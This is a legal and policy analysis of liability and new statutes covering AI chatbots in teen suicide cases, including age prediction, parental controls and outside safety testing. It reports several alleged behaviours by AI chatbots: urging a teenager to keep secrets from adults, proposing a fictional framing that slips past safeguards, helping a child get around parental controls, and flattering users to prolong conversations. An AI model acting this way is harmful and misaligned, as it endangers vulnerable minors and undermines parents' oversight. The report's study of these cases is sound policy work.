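The First Amendment also protects minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Teenagers have their own right to read and write dark stories. But companies will find it harder to use *Brown* to oppose a design in which the chatbot only asks users how old they are or whether they are all right.

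### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that someone else provided. If a user posts a dangerous message on a forum, the forum's owner is usually not liable for publishing it. An AI company could argue that this protection covers its chatbot because the chatbot recombines text written by other people in response to the user's own words.

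Section 230 is one of the weaker defences for ordinary chatbot answers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the section does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, explains that a company loses immunity when it materially contributes to creating the content. A model that writes a new paragraph for one user seems to do more than pass on what others have written, though the firm treats the question as open.

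The argument may be stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page or when another user designed the character. Character.AI lets users write a character's name and description and share the character with others. But Garcia alleged that such characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the user who wrote the description contributed only a small part of what the character said to her son.

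Conway did not rule on Section 230, but judges have considered it in social media cases, where the defence should be stronger because other users, not the company, wrote the posts. According to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), a California court allowed a negligence claim to proceed in 2023 because several of its theories did not depend on publishing other people's content. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. Those young plaintiffs could proceed because they were suing over the platforms' design. Their age did not lift the immunity, since Section 230 has no general exception for injuries to minors.

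### Misuse and terms of use

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT and broke its terms. Misuse can defeat or weaken a product claim, especially when nobody could have expected it. Families usually reply that a maker must plan for foreseeable misuse. Car makers, for example, have to design for crashes even though crashing isn't an intended use of a car.

By that standard, disguising a question as fiction is hard to call unforeseeable misuse when a teenager does it, because developers test for role-play and companion chatbots invite it. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT offered a fictional purpose before Adam claimed one. The misuse defence would be much stronger against an adult who knew exactly what the safeguards were for and spent weeks building a technical attack on them.

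Even if the misuse was foreseeable, a California jury can reduce an award by the user's share of the fault. The jury judges a minor against a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, so it should expect less caution from a 15-year-old than from an adult. It might also consider whether a suicidal teenager was able to follow a user agreement.

The terms of use give a company little protection against claims by a minor's family. Minors can generally disaffirm a contract, which means cancelling it because they were too young to be bound. Garcia disaffirmed any contract that Sewell had made with Character Technologies, and Judge Conway allowed her to seek the return of benefits the company had gained from him. Parents who sue for their own loss may never have agreed to the terms. OpenAI's rule that teenagers need a parent's consent shows that the company expected teenagers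 to use the product. If it accepted a 16-year-old's word that his parents had agreed, the family can argue that this was part of the defective design.

### Suicide as an intervening act

Defendants have long argued that suicide is a person's own decision and so breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court accepted this argument in negligence cases where the person could still understand and control the act, but not where the defendant's conduct had produced an uncontrollable impulse. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) also helps chatbot companies, because California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.

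A family can distinguish *Nally* because the counsellors in that case were accused of failing to get help, while the families accuse OpenAI of creating a danger. The distinction works well if a chatbot gave a child dangerous information or told him to keep a secret. It works less well for the girl with the novel, whose family mainly complains that the chatbot failed to notice. Her parents would have to argue that the chatbot helped create the danger, because weeks of attentive conversation drew her away from people who might have noticed.

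Families also argue that suicide cannot be an unforeseeable break in the chain of causation, because the safeguards exist to prevent it. OpenAI defended a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University by saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make about a teenager who has written openly about suicide for months, particularly when software has flagged his messages.

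Even if the harm was foreseeable, a California jury must decide whether the defect was a substantial factor in causing it. The defect need not be the only cause, but it usually isn't a substantial factor if the same death would have happened anyway. OpenAI relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and on the chatbot's referrals. His parents can accept that history and still argue that ChatGPT made his death more likely. But to win, they need a jury to find that he would more likely than not have lived without the defect, and research on groups of users can't establish that for one person.

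A minor's family can argue more plausibly than an adult's that an alert to relatives would have prevented the death. Parents can take a child to a doctor, stay up with her or remove dangerous items from the home, and they have legal authority that the family of a 30-year-old usually lacks. The company can respond with evidence that the parents already knew their child was unwell, or that earlier help had not worked.

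The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that four of the first eight suits in the California group make the more direct accusation that OpenAI violated a criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The families use the alleged violation to support a negligence claim, as Garcia did with the Florida law on sexual content. If they succeed, it would be very difficult for OpenAI to argue that the death was someone else's independent act. But the law requires deliberate help, and a chatbot's encouraging words don't show that anyone at the company meant to encourage a particular teenager. The families would probably need strong evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

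### Social media trials on the same theory

Lawyers for the families are reusing arguments from cases against social media companies, which have had mixed results so far. In California's state courts, the judge handling claims by young users ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products, but let negligence claims proceed. The first of the three trials that followed from the November 2025 ruling was due to begin on 27 January 2026.

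Epstein Becker Green wrote in 2026 that a jury had applied product liability logic to algorithm design. The firm expects more claims that engineering choices which direct people's attention are defects. The verdict should encourage chatbot plaintiffs because it shows that jurors can treat a digital design as a cause of harm. But it doesn't establish that a chatbot is a product, and a jury's verdict sets no precedent for other courts. Social media plaintiffs also complain mostly about features that keep children scrolling, such as recommendations, whereas the most dangerous feature of a chatbot may be its answers, which are closer to speech.

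Several states' separate federal case against Meta was heading for a trial with an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta reached a settlement that August, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A settlement can change a company's behaviour, but this one, like the settlement in Garcia, leaves the legal questions for later cases to decide.

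Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the Garcia order as evidence that courts are extending their attention to design from social media to standalone AI. That is a fair description of the trend, but it relies on pretrial rulings.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

California's main test of these arguments is a group of suits in San Francisco. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them as JCCP 5431 (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge decide their shared questions once, but each family must still prove its own claim. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it.

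Most of the early cases concern adults. Of the eight suits in the original request, only Raine (aged 16) and Lacey (17) involve minors. The family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, has since joined the group. Their claims include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and deliberate encouragement of suicide, according to Tech Justice Law.

The lawyers who asked for coordination say the cases share design features, including a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, a tendency to flatter, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. This overlap helps the families because evidence about how OpenAI built one version of ChatGPT could support many of their cases. But a feature can affect a 16-year-old and a 48-year-old very differently. If the judge considers memory and flattery mainly through the adult cases, the teenagers' families will need to show separately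 why the same design was more dangerous for a child.

Murphy's order paused all the cases, including any challenge to whether the families had valid claims, until a new judge took over. A court in Florida had answered the product question early, but the pause prevented an early answer here. In April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a separate suit over a murder-suicide continue, but he did not rule on the product theory either. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had argued the suit was too similar to one in state court, and that Seeborg doubted the state case would resolve everything.

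Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the California group of cases. The San Francisco Focal reported on 1 December that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question in those cases. If Schulman decides that it is a service, the families can still pursue negligence claims, but they would have to prove both that ChatGPT's design was unsafe and that OpenAI was careless.

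## Statutes and state lawsuits

Legislators can act before Judge Schulman decides whether ChatGPT is a product. A California statute sets duties for companion chatbots, and European Union law now treats software as a product for liability purposes. State attorneys general are suing OpenAI mostly under consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). It covers any AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Because this definition depends on what the system can do, it probably covers a general assistant that remembers users and discusses their feelings, even if the company sells it as a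 tool.

The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, along with some voice-controlled speakers. It also exempts video game characters that discuss only the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm. Cantor and colleagues imagine a child mentioning suicidal thoughts to a game character. That character would be exempt only if it couldn't talk about them. The law's duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to Californians, which in this example is the game's developer, not the company that trained the model.

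The central duty protects users of every age. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services when they express any of these, and the company must publish details of the protocol online.

The law sets no minimum accuracy for detecting disclosures, so a company whose classifier misses half of them could still argue that it maintains a protocol. The law also does not require the chatbot to ask whether the user is safe, or a person to review the conversation. It does not address fiction either. If a girl writes a heroine who is tired of everything, it is unclear whether the girl has "expressed" suicidal ideation, and a company could defend either reading.

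Adam Raine died before the law took effect, but his case shows how it might apply. The referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave him would largely meet the requirement. A family in the Raines' position would do better to argue that a protocol is not "for preventing" dangerous answers if it allows them after the referrals.

SB 243 adds three duties, none of which concerns self-harm, when a company knows that a user is a minor. The company must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. A company can avoid these duties by not learning its users' ages, and it is unclear whether a software estimate of age counts as knowledge. Companies must also disclose to all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

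Anyone injured because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is a product or that its design was defective, but it must still show that the violation caused the injury. The law has no rule for counting violations, so if a chatbot failed to give a referral after 50 disclosures, a court might count 50 violations, worth $50,000, or treat the inadequate protocol as one violation, worth $1,000. For a death, actual damages would normally be far larger than either amount. The right to sue adds to existing law, so a family can also bring claims for strict liability and negligence.

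### Adam's Law

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. Some of AB 1064's provisions returned in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

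The new law removes companies' incentive not to know a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors. Their replacements start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion has no delayed start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so there may be no required break reminders for minors for six months. The general suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

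From July, a company that admits minors must give a clear crisis referral when one is needed. If it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the text lets them offer a helpline connection instead. The 15-year-old who writes that she doesn't see why she should be around next year may get only the ordinary referral, because her message isn't clearly an imminent threat.

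Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent several kinds of reply that a filter for dangerous instructions would miss. A chatbot should not discourage a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam. It should not express or simulate romantic interest. Because "simulate" covers invented characters, this rule would apply to conversations like Sewell Setzer's. Nor should it encourage children to hide their chatbot use or get around parental controls, as Kimi K2 Thinking did when it promised to wait on another device.

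The ban on chatbots encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support could backfire. A cautious company might respond by having its chatbot withdraw whenever a teenager sounds upset, although clinical guidance recommends staying engaged. The better reading is that a chatbot can listen and ask questions while helping the child reach a person, but this isn't explicit in the statute.

By default, minors will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations, although the memory rule is looser from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The memory ban does not cover information needed for the child's safety, so ChatGPT could still carry a safety summary from one chat to the next.

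Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, companies must assess its risks to children and document what they did to reduce them. Independent auditors will check compliance. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue.

Earlier drafts collected by CalMatters included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. A family could have used that duty against a company that had followed every specific rule but still sold a dangerous chatbot. Under the final version, that family would have to rely on negligence and product liability.

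The same senator, Steve Padilla, proposed amending SB 243 through a separate bill, SB 300. It had passed the Senate 38–0 and was before the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

### New York's law and the federal bills

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes both laws as among the first of their kind, and California's as the first to include protections specifically for minors. New York's law applies the same rules to minors and adults. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services, and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human.

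New York's definition is narrower too. A companion must be designed to simulate a humanlike relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and continuing conversations about personal matters. Character.AI's characters fit this definition more easily than ChatGPT does. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a family whose child received no referral can't sue under it.

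| | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 | November 2025 |
| Whom it protects | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine age | All users |
| Response to a disclosure | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, plus a parental alert or direct helpline link if the threat is imminent | Crisis referral |
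| Who can enforce it | Injured users | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |

Two US Senate bills would create national rules. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. The act would settle the question now before Judge Schulman, but a family would still have to prove the defect and its link to the death.

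The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. It would also criminalize offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide or self-harm. As introduced, the bill defines a companion by what the company designed it to do, whereas SB 243 defines one by what it can do. A company could therefore argue that its general assistant falls outside the ban even if lonely teenagers use it as a friend. Both federal bills will have to be reintroduced if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

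Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to replace many of those laws, with an exception for child safety.

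An executive order can't repeal SB 243, but a federal statute could, so the wording of any federal child safety bill matters to the states. *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that 45 attorneys general backed the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act on 4 November 2026 because it would leave states free to act. The bill is aimed mainly at social media.

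### The European Union's new product liability rules

American courts are divided on whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts it as one, including AI systems used over the internet. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

If an update substantially changes a product, the directive treats the changed version as newly placed on the market, so the new rules can apply even to a chatbot first released in 2022. A major new model in ChatGPT would probably count as a substantial change, unlike a small correction.

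The harm people can claim for includes death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A teenager who survived a suicide attempt and developed a diagnosed disorder could claim for the disorder as well as any physical injury. Ordinary distress after an upsetting conversation would not be enough. Whether parents can recover for grief depends on national law.

Parents in France who brought a claim like the Raines' would have to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the particular needs of the product's intended users. Both factors help the parents, because a company that sells a teen version of a chatbot can hardly claim it couldn't foresee that a teenager would confide in the chatbot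 or write stories with it.

The company would probably reply that the parents are complaining about information rather than a product. The directive's introductory text excludes the content of digital files from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2021, when it held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

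Unlike a newspaper, however, which prints the same column for everyone, a chatbot composes an answer for one child and can take account of what she said a minute earlier. That is a reason to treat the answer as the product's behaviour. The parents would still have a safer claim if they challenged the missing escalation or the weak classifier, as American families do.

The directive helps families most by letting courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. Parents must first present enough to make their claim plausible, such as the chats on their child's phone. The disclosed evidence could include internal tests, classifier scores and records of what reviewers saw. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

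The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the parents establish a defect, the court presumes causation when the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, such as a burn from an overheating battery. This presumption may not help much after a suicide, because suicide has many causes and a court may hesitate to call it typical of a missing alert.

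Another presumption seems more useful. If the technology is so complex that the parents would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, the court must presume it once they show that it is likely. National judges will have to decide how much evidence is enough to show this. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the teenager was already suicidal and that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to get help. It can't rely on terms of use that exclude its liability, but a court can reduce the award if the user was partly at fault.

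A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so the parents would rely on the French law that implements it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass such laws. Germany's government approved such a bill in December 2025. A family in a country that misses the deadline may have to sue under the old rules, which courts would interpret in line with the new ones as far as the old wording allows.

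### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the complaint's other claims, so a Florida court may also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

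On 14 October, eight more states sued: West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho, Arkansas and Arizona. All of their attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a false appearance of safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

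In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. To win a penalty, the state has to show what OpenAI told people, that it was likely to mislead them, and that the company knew or should have known this. Unlike a family, the state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular child's death. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total will depend heavily on whether the court counts violations by advertisement, by user or in some other way.

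This makes some of the weaker evidence about harm much more valuable. OpenAI's test results can show what the company knew when it advertised, even though they can't show how many teenagers it injured. If OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe after its tests had shown GPT-4o doing worse in longer conversations, a state could present those assurances alongside the results. The date of each statement would be crucial, because parents would be harder to mislead after OpenAI publicly admitted the problem with long chats.

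The deception claims also depend on how specific OpenAI's statements were. Florida quotes its statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court might dismiss as a vague boast that no reasonable buyer would rely on. A statement that teenagers get particular protections by default is easier to prove false, because investigators can open a teen account and check. The deception claims also largely avoid OpenAI's free speech defence, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

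Florida's unfairness claims are closer to an ordinary product liability case. They accuse OpenAI of designing a dangerous product without adequate age checks or safety testing. The state alleges that ChatGPT caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the product's benefits do not outweigh it. The claims would therefore raise much of the same dispute over safer designs.

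Florida alleges that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT with false dates of birth, and that it collects their data without the parental consent that federal privacy rules require. The state is suing under its own law, not enforcing the federal one, and argues that breaking the federal standard is unfair under Florida law. To prove the claim, it needs records of who used the service, what OpenAI collected and what the company knew about users' ages. It doesn't need to show that a conversation harmed a child, so a win wouldn't establish whether ChatGPT's answers contribute to suicide.

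The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI, which has little to do with protecting teenagers in distress. The states have reason to expect a settlement, since Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state. A state can therefore win changes to a product without a ruling that the product was defective.

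In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI said that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

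The figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that most teenagers are hooked. They are less relevant to the few in danger, because an average can hide heavy use by a small group. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, that would add only three minutes to the average. Adam Raine, who exchanged hundreds of messages a day with ChatGPT, used it far more than the average teenager.

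### The evidence these laws will produce

SB 243 will produce the first mandatory public figures on crisis referrals. From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

The referral count will be hard to interpret, because the law doesn't require companies to report how many people used the chatbot, how many were minors, how many were referred or how many followed a referral. The reports may contain only the items the law lists, so a company can't add an age breakdown. If a chatbot gave one boy 100 referrals, the total would rise by 100.

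A better classifier could even make a company look worse. In the earlier example of a million users, halving the false alarms would cut the reported referrals from 11,410 to about 6,400, even though the same number of people at risk would be referred. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't name any or make companies publish their error rates.

The audits under Adam's Law could be much more informative, but the public won't see them. Earlier drafts required the state attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. In the final version, the attorney general can obtain an audit only for cause and must keep it confidential. Companies have to publish only a high-level description of their child safety policy.

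Adam's Law will preserve better evidence about individual cases. If a company has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of chatbot conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. A family that can't unlock a phone could then ask the company for those records. The duty won't help if the company never learns of the death. In Europe, the directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments in product liability cases, which should at least show how courts apply its presumptions.

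Many of the specific rules rest on untested assumptions. One requires a chatbot to remind users every three hours that it isn't human. The typical teenager, who spends only minutes on a chatbot, will never see that reminder. It may not help a heavy user either, since Sewell Setzer fell in love with a character he knew was software.

The one-hour limit has a better basis, because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. But short sessions can also be unsafe, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test showed. The daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's. The clause that sets the limits makes no exception for a crisis, so a girl who discloses suicidal thoughts after 59 minutes could lose the conversation a minute later unless the company designs its crisis protocol to keep it open.

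Researchers could test Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, by comparing how teenagers' emergency visits for self-harm change after that date in California and in states without such a law. These visits are far more common than deaths, so a moderate effect might be detectable. But companies may find it simpler to give every American teenager the Californian version of their chatbots, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

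## Age prediction, parental controls and bans on under-18s

Companies began changing their chatbots for minors before most of these laws applied. They did not publicly keep a comparable group of teenagers on the old version. If dangerous conversations then became rarer, the cause could be the changes, a new model released the same month, or teenagers leaving for another app.

| Change | Date | Who was affected | What outsiders tested |
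| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | September 2025 | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Whether settings worked and alerts arrived |
| Character.AI's end of open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Users the company judged to be under 18 | Little that is public |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | January 2026, with the EU to follow weeks later | Accounts on consumer plans | Whether adult accounts used by an apparent child moved to the teen version |
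| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Users who said they were 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI judged to be under 18 | The chatbot's answers before and after |

None of the outside tests measured whether teenagers harmed themselves less often or confided in more adults.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced that a model would predict a user's age from signals in the account's behaviour and the age the user had given. When OpenAI switched the system on, it was still learning which signals improved accuracy.

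If the model classifies an adult account as probably belonging to a minor, the account stays open but moves to the teen version. That version reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, material promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The January announcement also listed depictions of self-harm. A 40-year-old novelist misclassified as a teenager could therefore face the stricter rules on fiction.

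OpenAI emails the user, who can appeal through Persona, an identity verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once an adult has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. An adult who declines to verify can keep using ChatGPT, but only in the teen version.

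Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's help page gives an error rate, either for minors classified as adults or for adults classified as minors. With a given model, the company can usually lower one rate only by raising the other.

Suppose a million accounts have an adult date of birth, but 50,000 of them belong to minors. The model scores how likely each account is to be a minor's, and the company chooses the score at which an account moves to the teen version. The rates below are invented to show the trade-off:

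| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors moved to the teen version | 40,000 (80%) | 47,500 (95%) |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Adults wrongly moved | 19,000 (2%) | 95,000 (10%) |
| Share of moved accounts that belong to minors | 68% | 33% |

The looser cut-off protects 7,500 more minors and inconveniences 76,000 more adults, or about ten adults for each extra minor. That may be worthwhile if the adults only have to spend a minute sending a selfie. It looks worse if many of them refuse to verify, or if the teen version handles adults' distress badly.

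Appeals also return some minors to the adult version. If half of the 47,500 minors tried the selfie check and it wrongly passed one in ten of them, 2,375 would regain access, nearly doubling the number missed. The company will also hear much more about adults misjudged as minors than about minors misjudged as adults, since a 15-year-old who prefers the adult version has no reason to complain. If it adjusted its system according to complaints, it would miss too many minors.

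The most detailed outside test is in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about puberty, summer camp and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version.

A week-long test of a handful of accounts can't establish an error rate. The accounts also had little history, which puts a system that relies on patterns of use at a disadvantage. But OpenAI had said it would default to the safer version when it lacked information, and that should surely cover a week-old account whose user claims to be 13. The result suggests that the chatbot can use a child's age in its answer while the account's settings stay the same. That could also count against the company in court,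 under laws that depend on what a company knows.

### Answers before and after the teen version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, the day after Common Sense Media finished a round of tests on teen accounts. The testers repeated the prompts between 25 August and 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts on parent-linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

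| What the answers contained | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

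The answers sent teenagers to the adults around them more often and to hotlines less often. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. For prompts about depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Clinicians on the review panel judged much of the content sound, and in places better than before.

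The loss of questions seems more serious than the loss of hotline numbers, because many of the earlier questions checked whether the user was in immediate danger, the first step in clinical guidance. The new answers were also about half as long but harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth grade on matched prompts, so a frightened 13-year-old may get less from them.

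The teen version may not have caused any of this, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. The testers could have checked by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. If hotline referrals had also fallen by ten points for adults, the teen settings would probably not be the cause. If they had risen by two points for adults, the teen settings would appear to have caused a fall of twelve.

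### What linked parents can control

To use the parental controls, a parent creates a ChatGPT account and links it to the teenager's. The teenager must agree to the link. OpenAI requires under-18s to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, but it doesn't verify this at sign-up. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that a linked parent can set quiet hours and manage voice, image generation, saved memories, Study Mode and the use of chats for training.

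Some of these limits are loosely enforced. Common Sense Media's testers got around quiet hours by changing a setting on the device. Break reminders, which apply to teen accounts generally, appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, each time in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none. In a November 2025 evaluation, the Family Online Safety Institute found delays before the earlier controls took effect. OpenAI still warns in its documentation that some changes apply only to new conversations.

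OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't disclose how many families have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky expect this number to matter a great deal, because experience with social media suggests that most families don't understand parental controls or don't adopt them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a US technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) nevertheless recommends parental controls and targeted safeguards over age verification and blanket bans, arguing that age verification and bans have been ineffective on social media.

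Parental controls intrude less on adults than age checks do. But if 20% of teenagers in danger had accounts linked to a parent's and alerts worked half the time, parents would hear about only 10% of all such teenagers. Perfect alerts would raise that to 20%. Getting more families to link accounts would help at least as much as improving the software, but the families hardest to persuade may well include those whose children most need an adult to notice the danger.

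### Whether alerts arrive

ChatGPT's alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August 2026. After software flags a conversation, trained reviewers decide whether to contact the linked parent. OpenAI aims to send the alert within an hour.

Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's before any conversation, and had testers make explicit disclosures for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Accounts that testers had used for weeks did only slightly better. Before the August launch, one account sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted crisis resources, and produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts and also produced two alerts,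 each within an hour of testing on that subject. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation or was repeated when the disclosures continued.

The testers concluded that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. OpenAI, which reviewed a draft, said instead that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. That could explain some of the missing alerts but not all, because some test accounts had been linked for longer.

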